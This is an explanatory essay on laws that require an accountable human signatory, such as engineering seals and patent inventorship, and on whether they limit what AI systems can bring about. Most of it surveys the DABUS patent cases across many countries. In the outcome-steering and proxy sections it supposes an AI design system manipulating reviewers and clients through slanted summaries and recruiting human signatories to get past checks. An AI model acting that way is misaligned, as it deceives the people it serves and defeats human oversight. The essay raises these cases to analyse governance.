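# Laws that require an accountable human signatory, and whether they limit what AI systems can bring about

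## What a signatory requirement is and why it might limit an AI system

Many acts have legal effect only if a responsible person signs or is named. A patent application names an inventor, a drug trial has a sponsor, and a licensed engineer seals the drawings for a bridge. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules long before an AI system could do any of the work that the signature covers.

Suppose a developer in Los Angeles wants a footbridge over a public street and has an AI system design it. The system chooses the span, sizes the beams, runs the structural analysis and produces a full set of drawings. The Los Angeles Bureau of Engineering's *Structural Plan Check Requirements* call for plans and calculations stamped and signed by a licensed civil or structural engineer. The bureau's manual chapter on such bridges, *Pedestrian Bridges* (2020), lists stamped plans among twelve items that staff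 must confirm. Without the stamp, the city will not issue the permit, however good the design is. A Florida city ordinance, *Abutments, Bridges, and Culverts*, also requires a Florida registered engineer to draw the plans or direct the drawing, and the City Engineer to approve them.

The example goes somewhat beyond what anyone has demonstrated, but not absurdly far. In *From Perception to Autonomous Computational Modeling*, Wilke (2026) gave a team of AI agents a photograph of a steel shelf bracket. The agents estimated its dimensions and material, ran seven stress simulations and compared the results with design-code limits. They found that under a load of 200 newtons (the weight of about 20 kilograms) the stress at the bend would reach 480 megapascals, against an allowable 133, and they proposed doubling the thickness of the steel. The work took 22 minutes and cost about one dollar, while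 Wilke estimates that doing it manually would take two to four days. But a bracket is much simpler than a bridge, and even the thicker version failed when the whole load sat at its tip. In *Could AI design a bridge?*, Rustell (2025) dismisses the idea that AI will do the design while humans sign it off. Rustell, who runs an AI engineering firm, estimates that analysis and calculation make up only about 15% of the design process.

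Wilke keeps the engineer because a registered engineer must certify the agents' work. The certificate carries personal legal and professional liability, so this duty "cannot be delegated to an autonomous system, regardless of its accuracy".

### The terms

A signatory requirement is a rule under which an act has legal effect only if a qualified person puts their name to it and is accountable for it. That person is the signatory, whether the rule's term is inventor, engineer, sponsor, director or account holder.

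In law, a natural person is a human being, and a legal person is anything the law lets hold rights and duties, most often a company. Legislatures can define legal persons broadly. New Zealand, for example, gave the Whanganui River legal personhood in 2017 (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, 2025). But legislatures have not extended legal personhood to software. The law treats an AI system as property or as a program (Krook, *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, 2026), and patent offices have rejected applications that named an AI system called DABUS as the inventor. Someone else must therefore sign for an AI system's work wherever a signatory requirement applies.

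A proxy is a person who supplies the required name while someone or something else does the substantive work. This can be open and lawful, as when a senior engineer seals drawings that juniors prepared under close direction. A front is a proxy whose name conceals who or what is in control, such as an engineer who rents out a seal so that an unlicensed business can pass as licensed.

A signatory requirement also differs from ordinary supervision of an automated system. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper on human involvement in AI decisions, defines a "human-on-the-loop" as someone who can block or change a decision that the system would otherwise reach by itself. If that supervisor does nothing, the system's decision stands, whereas a permit that requires an engineer's signature is not issued until the engineer signs.

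### Five parts of any such rule

Every signatory requirement has five parts: the act that triggers it, who may sign, what the signature asserts, who checks the assertion, and the sanction if the assertion is false. The engineer's seal shows why distinguishing these parts is useful.

The requirement applies when plans are submitted for a permit. NCEES, the national council of American engineering licensing boards, offers its *Model Law* (2023) to state legislatures as a template. On who may sign, the *Model Law* reserves the title of professional engineer for individuals who qualify by education, experience and examination, and makes the licence non-transferable. Under the New Jersey Administrative Code, a seal means that the engineer takes professional responsibility for the document, by the standards of practice accepted on the day of sealing. The seal does not guarantee that the bridge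 will stand, but it does imply that the engineer either prepared the work or had responsible charge of it, which NCEES defines as "direct control and personal supervision".

A city reviewer reads the plans, but the state licensing board polices whether the engineer really supervised their preparation. The Los Angeles list has no item on supervision, and the board usually learns of a problem when somebody complains. If the engineer's assertion of supervision is false, the board can reprimand or fine the engineer, or suspend or revoke the engineer's license. Under the model law, it can do so even if the drawings contain no errors.

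The table applies the five parts to the five rules. It gives the usual position, and countries differ in the details.

| Signatory | Triggering act | Who may sign | What the signature asserts | Who checks | Sanction if false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventor | Filing a patent application | A natural person | Having devised the invention | Patent office, rarely; rivals in court | Loss of the patent |
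| Engineer | Submitting plans for a permit | A licensed natural person | Responsible charge of the work | City reviewer; licensing board | Fine or loss of licence |
| Sponsor | Starting a drug trial | A natural or legal person | Responsibility for the trial's conduct | Drug regulator; ethics committee | Halted trial or prosecution |
| Director | Registering a company | Usually a natural person | Consent to a director's duties | Company registry, lightly | Disqualification or personal liability |
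| Account holder | Opening a bank account | An identified natural or legal person | Identity and true ownership | The bank | Closed account or prosecution |

A company can sponsor a trial or hold an account, and some countries let one company serve as a director of another. In those cases the company is the signatory, and a human is involved through the company.

### Outcome-steering

Outcome-steering means choosing actions for their effect on a result in the world, including effects that run through other people's decisions. The chess program Stockfish does something similar on a small scale. It picks moves that lead towards checkmate whatever the opponent tries, although it can act only on the pieces. The example comes from *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI. The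 supplement adds that skill at steering doesn't determine the goal, since two equally able generals may pursue opposite ends.

Designing a footbridge involves steering too, and most of it is harmless, such as picking a deeper beam because a shallower one would sag. But the same system might pick a layout because the city's reviewer tends to approve that type without questions, or word its summary of the options so that the client chooses the one that requires years of monitoring by the system's own software. In both cases the system would get its result by influencing a person's decision rather than through the bridge's structure, and this could happen even if every figure in the drawings were correct and every signature genuine.

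If an AI system's steering could stay inside the technical task, society might have the bridges, drugs and reactors that capable systems design without having to trust those systems with anything wider. People disagree about whether training can produce such a system. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, an essay on AI that does large-scale research, argues that a system able to do hard, novel science will behave roughly as if it selected actions for their consequences. A commenter on the essay replied that a reactor design does affect the world, but that a system will not select designs for their effects on the world if training never rewards it for those effects.

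A signatory requirement bears on the problem from another side. It leaves the system's aims alone and restricts what its output can do unaided.

### The confinement claim and the proxy claim

The confinement claim is that a signatory requirement keeps an AI system's steering of outcomes within a bounded technical task. An AI system that designs a bridge produces only a document. Before the bridge can be built, somebody must seal the plans, somebody must approve the permit, a company with directors must sign the building contract, and an account holder must pay for the materials. Each of them can refuse, and each risks losing money, a licence or sometimes their liberty by agreeing carelessly. A system that tried to bring about anything beyond a sound bridge would have to get its plan past all of them, and they look for different faults. The rule requires no insight into what goes on inside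 the system, and it does not weaken as the system becomes more capable, because software cannot become a licensed engineer, however skilled it is. Such rules already govern the fields where errors kill, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes the spread of AI in safety-critical areas as slow.

The proxy claim is that a signatory requirement leaves the AI system's influence unchanged and creates a demand for people who lend their names. The rule determines who signs the drawing but not who chooses the span, the material or the supplier, so if the engineer seals what the system drew, the city gets the bridge the system designed. An engineer who receives in 22 minutes work that used to take days can check it properly only by giving up much of the time saved, and competitors will not do that. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that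 human approval in general degrades into rubber-stamping under a heavy flow of cases. The client is then mostly buying the engineer's name. Rustell observes that clients gladly pay more for a human partly because "there is somebody to blame when it goes wrong". The blame may also fall on the wrong person. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that oversight rules make frontline staff scapegoats for faults in systems they had little power to change. And one engineer's refusal to sign need not stop anything while other signatories are for hire. Krook notes that an AI agent with access to a payment card can already recruit people through online labour platforms, so the system might even find another signatory itself.

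### Three purposes

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "accountable", which covers three separate purposes. A signatory can be there to compensate victims, to check the work competently, or to refuse. The Los Angeles list provides for each separately. Proof of insurance means there will be money to compensate anyone the bridge injures. The engineer's stamp and a review by a second licensed engineer inside the bureau mean that competent people check the plans. The power to refuse lies partly with those engineers and finally with the Board or the City Council, because no municipal ordinance provides for such bridges and staff may not approve one on their own.

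*Society-in-the-Loop* (2017), an early paper on the governance of algorithms, separated two of the purposes. A human in the loop can spot and correct misbehaviour, and can also bear the consequences of a mistake, which gives that person a reason to prevent mistakes. Refusal requires more than the ability to correct mistakes and a reason to prevent them. *New Jersey Ethics, Statutes, & Regulations for Professional Engineers* (2022), a training course from Ezekiel Enterprises, reproduces a code of ethics under which engineers may approve only documents that conform to the applicable standards. If someone overrules them and life or property is in danger, they must notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority. The duty to notify matters because an engineer who merely declines can quickly be replaced by another.

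A rule can serve one purpose well and fail at another. Leibo and colleagues suggest that AI agents might have to carry registered capital or insurance against the damage they do. Such a fund could compensate victims in full even if nobody had checked the design. A retired engineer with no insurance and few assets might check every calculation carefully and still be unable to pay for the damage if the structure collapsed.

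Software can check designs without a person. In *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026), AI agents propose structures, and a conventional structural solver and a code checker, neither of which the agents can influence, determine whether each design passes. Such software can reject a beam that breaks a coded limit, but it cannot flag that the bridge leads to the wrong place or that the client chose it because of a slanted summary. A signatory requirement can limit outcome-steering only if the signatory is able to notice such problems and is hard to replace after refusing to sign.

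## Why patent offices refused applications that named DABUS

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, has tried to put an AI system in the signatory's place on a patent form. On 17 October 2018 he applied to the UK Intellectual Property Office for a patent on a food or drink container with a fractal shape (a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales). Three weeks later he applied for another, on a flashing beacon that attracts attention in an emergency. Both forms stated that Thaler was not the inventor. Companies routinely apply for patents on what their employees invent, but an applicant who is not the inventor must also file a statement identifying the inventor. In July 2019 Thaler filed statements that named the AI system, DABUS, as the inventor.

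### What Thaler said DABUS did

DABUS is an artificial neural system that Thaler built, trained, owns and set running. The name stands for Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience, or Unified "Science" in the American papers. Thaler attached an explanation to the forms, part of which is reproduced in the High Court's *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2025). He said that DABUS was trained only in general knowledge of the field, conceived of each invention independently and identified it as new and important. He argued that a human who had received the same training and done the same would count as the inventor.

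Thaler also explained that he did not name himself because he had not done what would make him the inventor. He accepted that a person can sometimes be the inventor of what a machine produces, for example by writing a program to solve a particular problem, choosing its data skilfully or recognising which output is inventive, but he said that he had done none of these things. He also had a strategic reason. He and his collaborators, including the patent attorney Robert Jehan and Ryan Abbott, a law professor at the University of Surrey, were filing parallel applications around the world. They wanted to establish that AI systems can make inventions and that the systems' owners can obtain the patents, and naming Thaler as the inventor would not have tested either point.

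No British court checked whether Thaler's claim that DABUS had generated the inventions was true. The UK Supreme Court stressed in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023) that the patent office could not question his factual claims, and that the question whether DABUS generated the inventions "has therefore never been investigated". The judges assumed that it had and decided the legal questions on that basis. The American patent office did not challenge the claim either. The litigation is therefore poor evidence of what an AI system could invent in 2018. The courts did not need to find out, for instance, how many other ideas DABUS had produced, or who decided that these two were worth the cost of a patent.

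### The UK Supreme Court's reasoning

The British case depended on two sections of the Patents Act 1977. Section 7 lists who may receive a patent: the inventor, someone who held the rights from the moment of invention (usually the inventor's employer), or a successor to either. The list ends "and to no other person". The section defines the inventor as "the actual deviser of the invention". Section 13 requires the applicant to identify the person or persons he believes to be the inventor and, if he is not the inventor himself, to indicate how he came to have the right to the patent. Thaler had sixteen months from filing to do both.

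Lord Kitchin, with whom the other four judges agreed, first considered the meaning of "inventor". The Act defines an inventor as the deviser of an invention, and in ordinary usage a deviser is a person. The rest of the Act fits that reading. It gives the inventor a right to be named on the patent, for instance, and only persons have rights. Earlier case law had described the inventor as the natural person who came up with the inventive concept, which is why a company can own a patent but cannot be an inventor. DABUS is neither a natural nor a legal person. Every British judge who considered the question agreed that DABUS could not be an inventor, including the one who would have let Thaler's applications go ahead.

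Thaler next argued that he owned DABUS's inventions because he owned DABUS. He relied on a common-law doctrine called accession, under which the owner of a thing also owns what it produces, so the farmer who owns a cow owns its calf. Lord Kitchin answered that the doctrine covers new tangible property produced by existing tangible property, and a concept for a container is not tangible. He added that any right to a patent has to come through an inventor, and here there was none.

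Lord Justice Arnold had explained more fully in the Court of Appeal's *Thaler v Comptroller* (2021) that before anyone files for a patent, an invention is a piece of information, and English law does not recognise property in information. He illustrated this with an Australian dispute over a nectarine, in which a rival stole four twigs from the breeder's orchard, grafted them and grew his own trees. The breeder won an order for the wood that had grown from the grafts because the rival had abused a trade secret, not because the breeder owned the genetic information in the twigs. Arnold added that if two people independently devise the same thing, each may apply for a patent and neither has a claim to the other's application, which is not how ownership of a calf works.

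The patent office does not check whether a statement of inventorship is correct. Lord Kitchin described the bar as deliberately low, because the office lacks the resources to investigate every claim, and an applicant who makes a genuine mistake about the inventor can still keep the patent. But the office may reject a statement that is defective on its face, such as one that traces the right from A to B when the applicant is C. Thaler's statements were defective because they identified no person as the inventor and based his right to a patent on owning a machine, which gave him no such right in law. He had not made a factual mistake about who did the work. Under section 13, an application without a proper statement "shall be taken to be withdrawn", so his applications lapsed without any examiner deciding whether the container or the beacon deserved a patent.

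Thaler lost the chance of a monopoly, but the designs remained usable. A manufacturer can produce the container whether or not the law recognises an inventor, whereas nobody may build the footbridge in Los Angeles without an engineer's seal. Thaler's international application made the designs public, and others may copy them without paying him where no patent covers them. The inventor requirement therefore limits what an AI system can bring about much less than the engineer's seal does. It can still reduce the money to be made from a machine's ideas, and perhaps the effort that people put into generating them.

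### The dissent of Lord Justice Birss

Lord Justice Birss, who dissented in the Court of Appeal, thought the case had little to do with artificial intelligence. He called it an object lesson in advocacy "being distracted by glamour". He agreed that only a person can be an inventor, but reasoned that an invention may have no inventor. He read section 13 as requiring the applicant to state a belief, and Thaler had honestly stated his belief that no person had devised these inventions. In Birss's view, when an invention has no inventor, the office simply has no name to print on the patent.

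Birss supported this reading with legislative history that neither side had raised. Under the previous Act, of 1949, an applicant who was not the inventor had to file the inventor's written assent. In 1970 a committee on the patent system, the Banks Committee, reported that employers could not always tell whose assent they needed, and that the patent office could not check the declarations, so they provided "no real safeguard" against people obtaining patents wrongfully. The committee proposed that applicants should merely name those they believed to be the inventors, and Birss read the 1977 Act as adopting this proposal. On his view, the office does not endorse anyone's claim when it grants a patent, and a person with a better claim can challenge the grant. Probably nobody had a better claim to DABUS's output than Thaler, so his claim might never be tested. Birss accepted that Parliament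 had deliberately designed the system to allow this.

Birss also thought that if Thaler had named himself as the inventor, the office would have taken the form at face value and granted the patents. He gave the example of a burglar who breaks into Thaler's office, copies DABUS's description of an invention and files it under the burglar's own name. That patent too would be granted, and it would remain in force until someone with a better right challenged it. Under the majority's reading, an applicant refused for openly naming a machine could therefore have obtained the patent by falsely naming himself.

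Lady Justice Elisabeth Laing replied that an applicant who cannot say who the inventor is differs from one who insists that there is no such person. Somebody may still qualify if the inventor is merely unknown, but an applicant who denies that one exists has himself disclosed that section 7 cannot apply. Her reasoning is closer to the wording of section 13, which requires the applicant to identify a person. The Supreme Court sided with the majority, even though the Chartered Institute of Patent Attorneys had intervened in support of Birss's reasoning.

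The Supreme Court did not, however, dispute Birss's description of how little the office checks, and it agreed that examining genuine and plausible statements of inventorship is not part of the office's job. It also observed that Thaler had never claimed that he was the inventor and had used DABUS as a highly sophisticated tool. If he had, the outcome "might well have been different". German and Swiss courts, the UK High Court in 2025 and American patent guidance have since taken up that possibility. The same container from the same machine might therefore have received a British patent if Thaler had filled in the form differently. This supports the proxy claim, at least for the patent office's own checks.

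### The same result under other laws

Under American law, each inventor must normally also sign an oath or declaration that "such individual believes himself or herself to be the original inventor". When Thaler applied in July 2019, he submitted this statement on DABUS's behalf, along with a document that purported to transfer DABUS's rights to him. The patent office treated the applications as incomplete.

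In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit upheld that decision almost entirely on the meaning of the word "individual". Since 2011 the Patent Act has defined an inventor as an "individual", which in American statutes means a human being unless Congress indicates otherwise. When Congress wants to include companies, it tends to use wider words such as "whoever". The Act also refers to the individual as "himself or herself" and never as "itself". Thaler objected that a bar on machine inventors would make patentability depend on how an invention was made, contrary to another section of the Act. The court answered that that section concerns whether an invention is obvious and has no bearing on who can be an inventor. In April 2023 the US Supreme Court declined to review the case.

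Thaler lost a parallel copyright case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, after naming another of his AI systems as the author of a picture. The US Supreme Court declined to review the case on 2 March 2026.

At the European Patent Office, which examines applications for most of Europe, Thaler tried a fallback similar to Birss's solution. His main request named DABUS as inventor, and his alternative request named no one. The office's Legal Board of Appeal rejected both in December 2021, in case J 8/20. According to the European Patent Office's *Press Communiqué of 6 July 2022 on decision J 8/20* (2022), the board rejected the main request because an inventor must have legal capacity. On the alternative, it held that an applicant's account of where the right to the patent came from must fit the European Patent Convention, and that the office may check whether it does. The Convention gives that right to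 the inventor or the inventor's successor in title, and owning the machine did not make Thaler either one. Birss had warned that the European rules differ from the British ones, so the decision does not refute his reading of the 1977 Act, but it does show that an application naming no inventor fails at the European office too.

Australia is the only country where Thaler persuaded a court that a machine could be an inventor. In July 2021 Justice Beach of the Federal Court held that "inventor" is an agent noun, like "dishwasher", and that such nouns can refer to a thing or a person. He found nothing in the Australian Act to exclude a machine, and thought Thaler could derive title from owning and controlling DABUS. In April 2022 five judges of the Full Federal Court reversed his decision. They accepted that the dictionary did not settle the matter and relied on the structure of the Act, under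 which the right to a patent must originate with a human inventor. In November 2022 the High Court of Australia refused permission for a further appeal.

New Zealand's statute uses the same phrase as Britain's, "actual deviser", and its High Court reached the same conclusion in 2023. Japan's Intellectual Property High Court upheld a refusal in January 2025, holding that the Patent Act allows patents only for inventions by natural persons and that changing this would require legislation. In Canada, Thaler appealed to the Federal Court in December 2025 after the Commissioner of Patents refused his application. India refused his application in July 2026 because it lacked both a human inventor and an inventive step, meaning that the claimed advance was too obvious to deserve a patent. If the finding of obviousness is right, the application would have failed even if it had named a human inventor.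 The British and American courts never reached the question of obviousness.

South Africa granted the patent in July 2021, and supporters of machine inventorship have often cited the grant. The South African office checks that an application's papers are in order, without examining whether it meets the substantive requirements for a patent, and leaves disputes over validity to the courts. The application came through the international filing system, in which Thaler had already listed DABUS as inventor. The grant shows that an application naming a machine as inventor can pass a check of its paperwork, but it came with no reasoning on whether a machine can invent. IPKat's *No take-backs for Thaler on AI inventorship claim* (2025) calls the grant's significance "overblown".

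| Place | Date | Body | Ground | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | December 2023 | Supreme Court | Inventor must be a natural person; owning the machine gives no right to a patent | Final; applications treated as withdrawn |
| United States | August 2022 | Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit | "Individual" means a human being | Final; Supreme Court refused review in April 2023 |
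| European Patent Office | December 2021 | Legal Board of Appeal | Inventor must have legal capacity; an owner is not a successor in title | Final |
| Australia | April 2022 | Full Federal Court | Right to a patent must originate with a human inventor | Final; High Court refused leave in November 2022 |
| New Zealand | March 2023 | High Court | "Actual deviser" means a natural person | Appeal dismissed |
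| Japan | January 2025 | Intellectual Property High Court | Patents are available only for what natural persons invent | Refusal upheld |
| Canada | 2025 | Commissioner of Patents | Inventor must be a natural person | Appeal to the Federal Court filed in December 2025 |
| India | July 2026 | Patent Office | No human inventor; no inventive step | Refused |
| South Africa | July 2021 | Patent office | None given; formal check only | Granted |

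### The policy arguments

Much of Thaler's case concerned what the law ought to be, as Birss complained. Thaler and Abbott made two main arguments. First, a machine needs no reward for inventing, but the people who build and run it do, and patents on its output would encourage them to invest in such machines and publish the results instead of keeping them secret. Second, if the law accepts only human inventors, applicants have a reason to name a person who contributed little, and the public register then credits people with work they did not do.

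The two arguments conflict more than their supporters tend to admit. If an owner can get a patent by naming a convenient human, the incentive largely survives, but the register becomes less accurate. Preventing this keeps the register accurate but removes the incentive. Thaler accepted that loss for himself by refusing to sign as inventor. An owner who only wants the patent has good reason to name a human instead, and on Birss's account, the British patent office would do little to stop them.

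The courts replied that these were questions for legislatures. The Federal Circuit called Thaler's policy arguments speculative and without a basis in the text of the Patent Act. He had also cited the US Constitution's clause on promoting "the progress of science and the useful arts", and the court answered that this clause gives Congress a power, which it used to pass the Act. In the British case, Elisabeth Laing wrote that Parliament did not have thinking machines in mind in 1977, and that patents for their inventions would require an amendment. Lord Kitchin quoted her with approval. The British government had already consulted on the question, and in 2022 it decided to leave patent law unchanged.

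The UK Supreme Court expressly left open whether inventions generated by AI should be patentable and whether the meaning of "inventor" should be widened to include machines. It acknowledged that rapid advances in AI may have made both questions more important since Thaler filed. The Federal Circuit likewise left open whether inventions that humans make with the assistance of AI can be patented. Neither court said how much a person must contribute to count as the inventor of something that an AI system largely worked out.

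## What happens when a human is named for an AI-generated invention

In May 2022, Thaler split off another British application for the same container and beacon from an international application. At first he identified no inventor for it, and in July 2022 he told the patent office that he did not believe he was the inventor. On 22 December 2023, two days after the UK Supreme Court ruled against him, he filed a form naming himself as the inventor.

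Thaler named himself as the inventor but still maintained that DABUS had made the inventions. He wrote on the first page of the application that DABUS had "conceived autonomously" the inventions, and in an addendum that he was "not an inventor under traditional criteria". A hearing officer at the patent office refused the application in August 2024. Thaler appealed to the High Court, where Michael Tappin KC, sitting as a deputy judge, dismissed the appeal on 1 September 2025.

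### Why the form was "obviously defective"

The Supreme Court had let the patent office reject a statement of inventorship that is "obviously defective", as Thaler's earlier forms were. His new form named a person, so Tappin had to decide whether a form that names a person can also be obviously defective.

He thought it could. Suppose an applicant names himself and a Dr X as inventors, but adds that Dr X devised the invention and that he is Dr X's employer. The applicant's own statement shows that he is not an inventor, so the office does not need to investigate.

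Thaler explained that his view of the facts had not changed, only his understanding of the law. Tappin was not persuaded, because the Supreme Court had confirmed that a machine cannot be an inventor but had not changed what makes a person one. He accepted that Thaler's belief might still have changed, for good reasons or bad, so he judged the form only by the documents that came with it. In those documents, Thaler repeated his original account of how DABUS had devised the inventions without him. His remark about traditional criteria could only mean that he had not contributed enough to be even a co-inventor.

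Ryan Abbott, who argued this part of the case for Thaler, replied that nobody knows how much a person must contribute to an AI-generated invention. He said it might be enough to have trained, started or owned the system, or to have been the first to appreciate its output, so Thaler could reasonably believe that he qualified. Tappin declined to say which of these would be enough. His decision concerns a contradiction in Thaler's papers and leaves open whether someone who did what Thaler did could be an inventor under British law.

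Thaler also lost on timing. Tappin held that the international application had lapsed in Britain in June 2021, when the deadline for naming a person passed. By May 2022 there was no live application from which to split a new one, so the new application could not keep the original filing date. The hearing officer had recognised that the earlier application, which was already public, would then very probably have shown that the invention was no longer new. Correcting the name late could therefore have prevented Thaler from getting a patent even if the form had been in order.

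In November 2025 the High Court refused Thaler permission to appeal. His new lawyers had argued for the first time that the office may read only the form, not an addendum. If he were right, an applicant could name a person, state in an addendum that this person invented nothing, and still oblige the office to proceed. Thaler also argued that a person who devises a program is the inventor of anything the program devises. Tappin found that neither argument had a real prospect of success, although Thaler could still ask the Court of Appeal for permission.

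### The price of candour

Lord Justice Birss had suggested in 2021 that the office would have accepted Thaler's name at face value, and the office's barrister, Stuart Baran, confirmed this at the Supreme Court hearing. Lord Kitchin asked whether the Comptroller, who heads the office, could have objected if the application had named Thaler as the inventor. Baran replied, "What would have happened if that form landed on the Comptroller's desk is nothing." He added that the office does not ask whether the real inventor was a colleague or check that the named person exists.

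Thaler complained to the High Court that the office was treating him worse because he had been open about the AI system's role. Tappin agreed that an applicant who named himself and kept quiet about the AI system would have met no objection, but he did not think this could make a defective form valid. He suggested that a rule requiring applicants to identify AI-generated inventions might be considered, but said this was not a matter for him.

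A disclosure rule would not do much by itself. An applicant who admitted that a machine had done all the inventing would lose the patent, as Thaler did, so such applicants would have a strong reason to break the rule. It would work better if concealment were a ground for cancelling a patent. A challenger would then need to show only that the applicant had hidden the system's role, which is easier than proving that no human had the idea. Alternatively, Parliament could allow patents on AI-generated inventions, which would give applicants much less reason to hide the system's role.

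### "Prompted" and "created" in Germany

Thaler offered the German courts several ways of describing the container's origin. He first asked to name DABUS as the inventor or, failing that, to name nobody. Two further versions named Thaler as the inventor. One would add to the description of the invention that an artificial intelligence called DABUS had created it. The other would state in the inventor entry that Thaler had prompted DABUS to generate the invention. In June 2024 the Federal Court of Justice allowed only this last version (*DABUS*, case X ZB 5/22).

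The judges required applicants to name the inventor clearly and without contradiction. If the description credits DABUS with creating the invention, a reader cannot tell whether the applicant is mentioning a tool or denying that he is the inventor. By contrast, saying that Thaler "prompted" DABUS presents it as a means he used, and the judges treated those extra words as legally irrelevant.

The German test for inventorship is lenient. A person qualifies by making a contribution that significantly influenced the overall success, even if the contribution is not itself inventive. Contributions that had no real effect on the solution do not count, nor does work done on somebody else's instructions. The judges left open whether building or owning an AI system is enough, or whether the person must do something closer to the result, such as starting the search or choosing among the system's proposals.

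The judges were confident that an applicant can always find someone to name, even if he believes that the AI system made the main contribution. According to the scientific literature they cited, no existing system searches for technical solutions without any human preparation or influence. That may well be right, but it is not enough to support their conclusion, because human preparation of a system does not mean that any one person significantly influenced a given result. The engineers who train a general-purpose model influence everything it produces, yet few people would call them the inventors of a gadget that a customer gets from it years later. The less direction users give, the harder it will be to find a human whose contribution was significant.

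A patent applicant in Germany must name the inventor truthfully, but the patent office is in principle not responsible for checking. A mistake has no direct effect on the application. Anyone who claims to be the true inventor can demand a transfer of the rights and a correction of the record.

Thaler disputes the wording that the judges accepted. "DABUS is not a prompting system," he told R&D World, and he complained that nobody had asked him whether the statement was correct. The Federal Court of Justice, however, recorded it as his own fallback request. The dispute may be partly about translation, since Tappin's judgment gives "caused" as an alternative to "prompted". If a German patent follows, it will name Thaler as the inventor and include the description of DABUS's role that he rejects.

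### The Swiss finding that Thaler was the inventor

Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) went further than the German judges and found that Thaler was the inventor. In its *Urteil vom 26. Juni 2025* (2025), case B-2532/2024 (misprinted as B-2532/2025 in the British judgment), the court agreed with everyone else that a machine cannot be named and that an application must name somebody, and then considered what Thaler had done.

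Thaler, who wanted a patent, insisted that he had not even given DABUS a problem to solve. The patent office, which opposed him, argued that DABUS could not have produced the invention without further human input, but did not specify what input. The judges left this dispute open because both sides accepted that Thaler had supplied data, helped to train DABUS and sent the finished invention to his patent attorneys. From that last step, the judges concluded that he had recognised the invention as something a patent could protect. Together, these contributions made him an inventor.

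The Swiss judges had little evidence for their conclusion about recognition. In his British papers, Thaler had credited that recognition to DABUS. Someone who forwards a machine's output to attorneys may have judged it himself or may have trusted the machine's assessment, and the judges cited nothing to show which had happened. Their ruling ordered the office to resume its examination with Thaler named as inventor, but did not grant him a patent. He had to pay five-sixths of the costs because this was only his third choice of outcome.

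### Conception in American law

Under American law, inventorship depends on who conceived the invention. To conceive it, a person must have formed "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention" in their mind. A general goal or research plan is not enough. Someone who only wants a food container that stacks well, for example, has not conceived a container whose wall has a fractal profile, with matching bulges and hollows on its inner and outer surfaces. The idea must be clear enough that someone with ordinary skill could make the invention without extensive research or experiment.

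In February 2024 the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) issued guidance on how to apply this to AI. It borrowed the test for joint inventors from *Pannu v. Iolab* (1998), which requires each person to have made a significant contribution. The office extended that requirement to a single person working with an AI system, according to Mondaq's *The Human Element*. Mondaq's *All AI Patent Assistance Is Not Created Equal* lists some of the factors examiners were to consider, including whether the person had built the prompt around a specific problem, designed or refined the system's training, or seriously evaluated and modified its output.

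The office withdrew all of this on 28 November 2025. The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) explains that *Pannu* is for deciding which of several people are inventors, and that an AI system is not a person, so no question of joint inventorship arises when one human works with an AI system. Examiners should ask only whether that human conceived the invention. The office compares AI systems to laboratory equipment and research databases. It accepts that they may "generate ideas" but still regards them as tools.

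Lawyers disagree about how much the new standard changed. *All AI Patent Assistance Is Not Created Equal* calls it more demanding, while *The Human Element* says it adds no new law. The standard is stricter as written, because a person can contribute significantly to an idea without ever having the complete idea in mind. But it could be more lenient in practice, because the office has dropped the factors that drew attention to the human's share of the work and presumes that the people named on an application are the inventors.

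The notice does not settle the hardest case, in which a system produces a complete solution and a person reads and understands it. That person has a definite idea of the whole invention, but got it from the machine. Dickinson Wright's *Using AI To Innovate* (2026) also leaves open who could be named if an AI system alone generated the inventive idea. One passage of the notice suggests that understanding is not enough. To patent a new plant variety, a person must have contributed to creating the plant and recognized that it is unique, and the office applies this rule to varieties bred with the help of AI. But the rule comes from the special wording of plant patent law and may not apply to containers or drugs.

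Tappin wrote that the USPTO already requires applicants to identify AI-generated inventions. The November notice, issued after his judgment, contains no such duty. Novak Druce Carroll's *AI-Assisted Inventions* (2026) confirms that applicants have no general obligation to disclose their use of AI, although they must disclose information material to whether the invention can be patented. A chat log showing that no human conceived the invention would presumably be material, but the applicant has the log and must decide whether to hand it over.

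The notice can even make an AI system's role less visible. If a foreign application names a person and an AI system as joint inventors, the American application based on it must list only the person. If the foreign application names only an AI system, the applicant cannot rely on its earlier filing date.

### How a false name can still be attacked

Because patent offices check so little, the main risk of falsely claiming to be an inventor comes after the patent is granted. An American case shows how this risk arises. Fortress Iron sued a competitor, Digger Specialties, for infringing two patents on cable railing panels. Alston & Bird's *Patent Case Summaries April 8, 2026* (2026) describes how Digger learned during the lawsuit of two contributors to the invention who were not named on the patents. Steptoe's *Federal Circuit Holds AIA Patents Invalid for Incorrect Inventorship* reports that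 Fortress admitted leaving them off by mistake and asked the trial court to correct the patents. But the law requires notice and a hearing for everyone concerned, and Fortress could not find one of the two. In April 2026 the Federal Circuit held that a patent with the wrong inventors is invalid if nobody can correct it. Bloomberg Law's *Inventorship Issue Dooms Railing Patents at Federal Circuit* (2026) describes the omission of the missing man, a Chinese inventor, as fatal to the patents.

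Mondaq's *Who Invented That?* applies the decision to AI. Fortress might have saved its patents by finding the missing inventor. But if a lawsuit revealed that an AI system had conceived an invention entirely by itself, the owner would have no human to name instead, and the patent apparently could not be saved. The article presents this as a hypothetical and cites no patent attacked on that ground. Mondaq's *AI And Patentability* also discusses only what challengers may argue. Lawyers are at least preparing for such challenges. Kenton and Hopfinger (2026), in *Where AI Patent Risk Begins And How Records Can Help*, report that litigators assessing a competitor's AI portfolio increasingly ask who invented the technology. Patent records cannot show how often an AI system did the inventing, because applicants in these countries do not have to report it.

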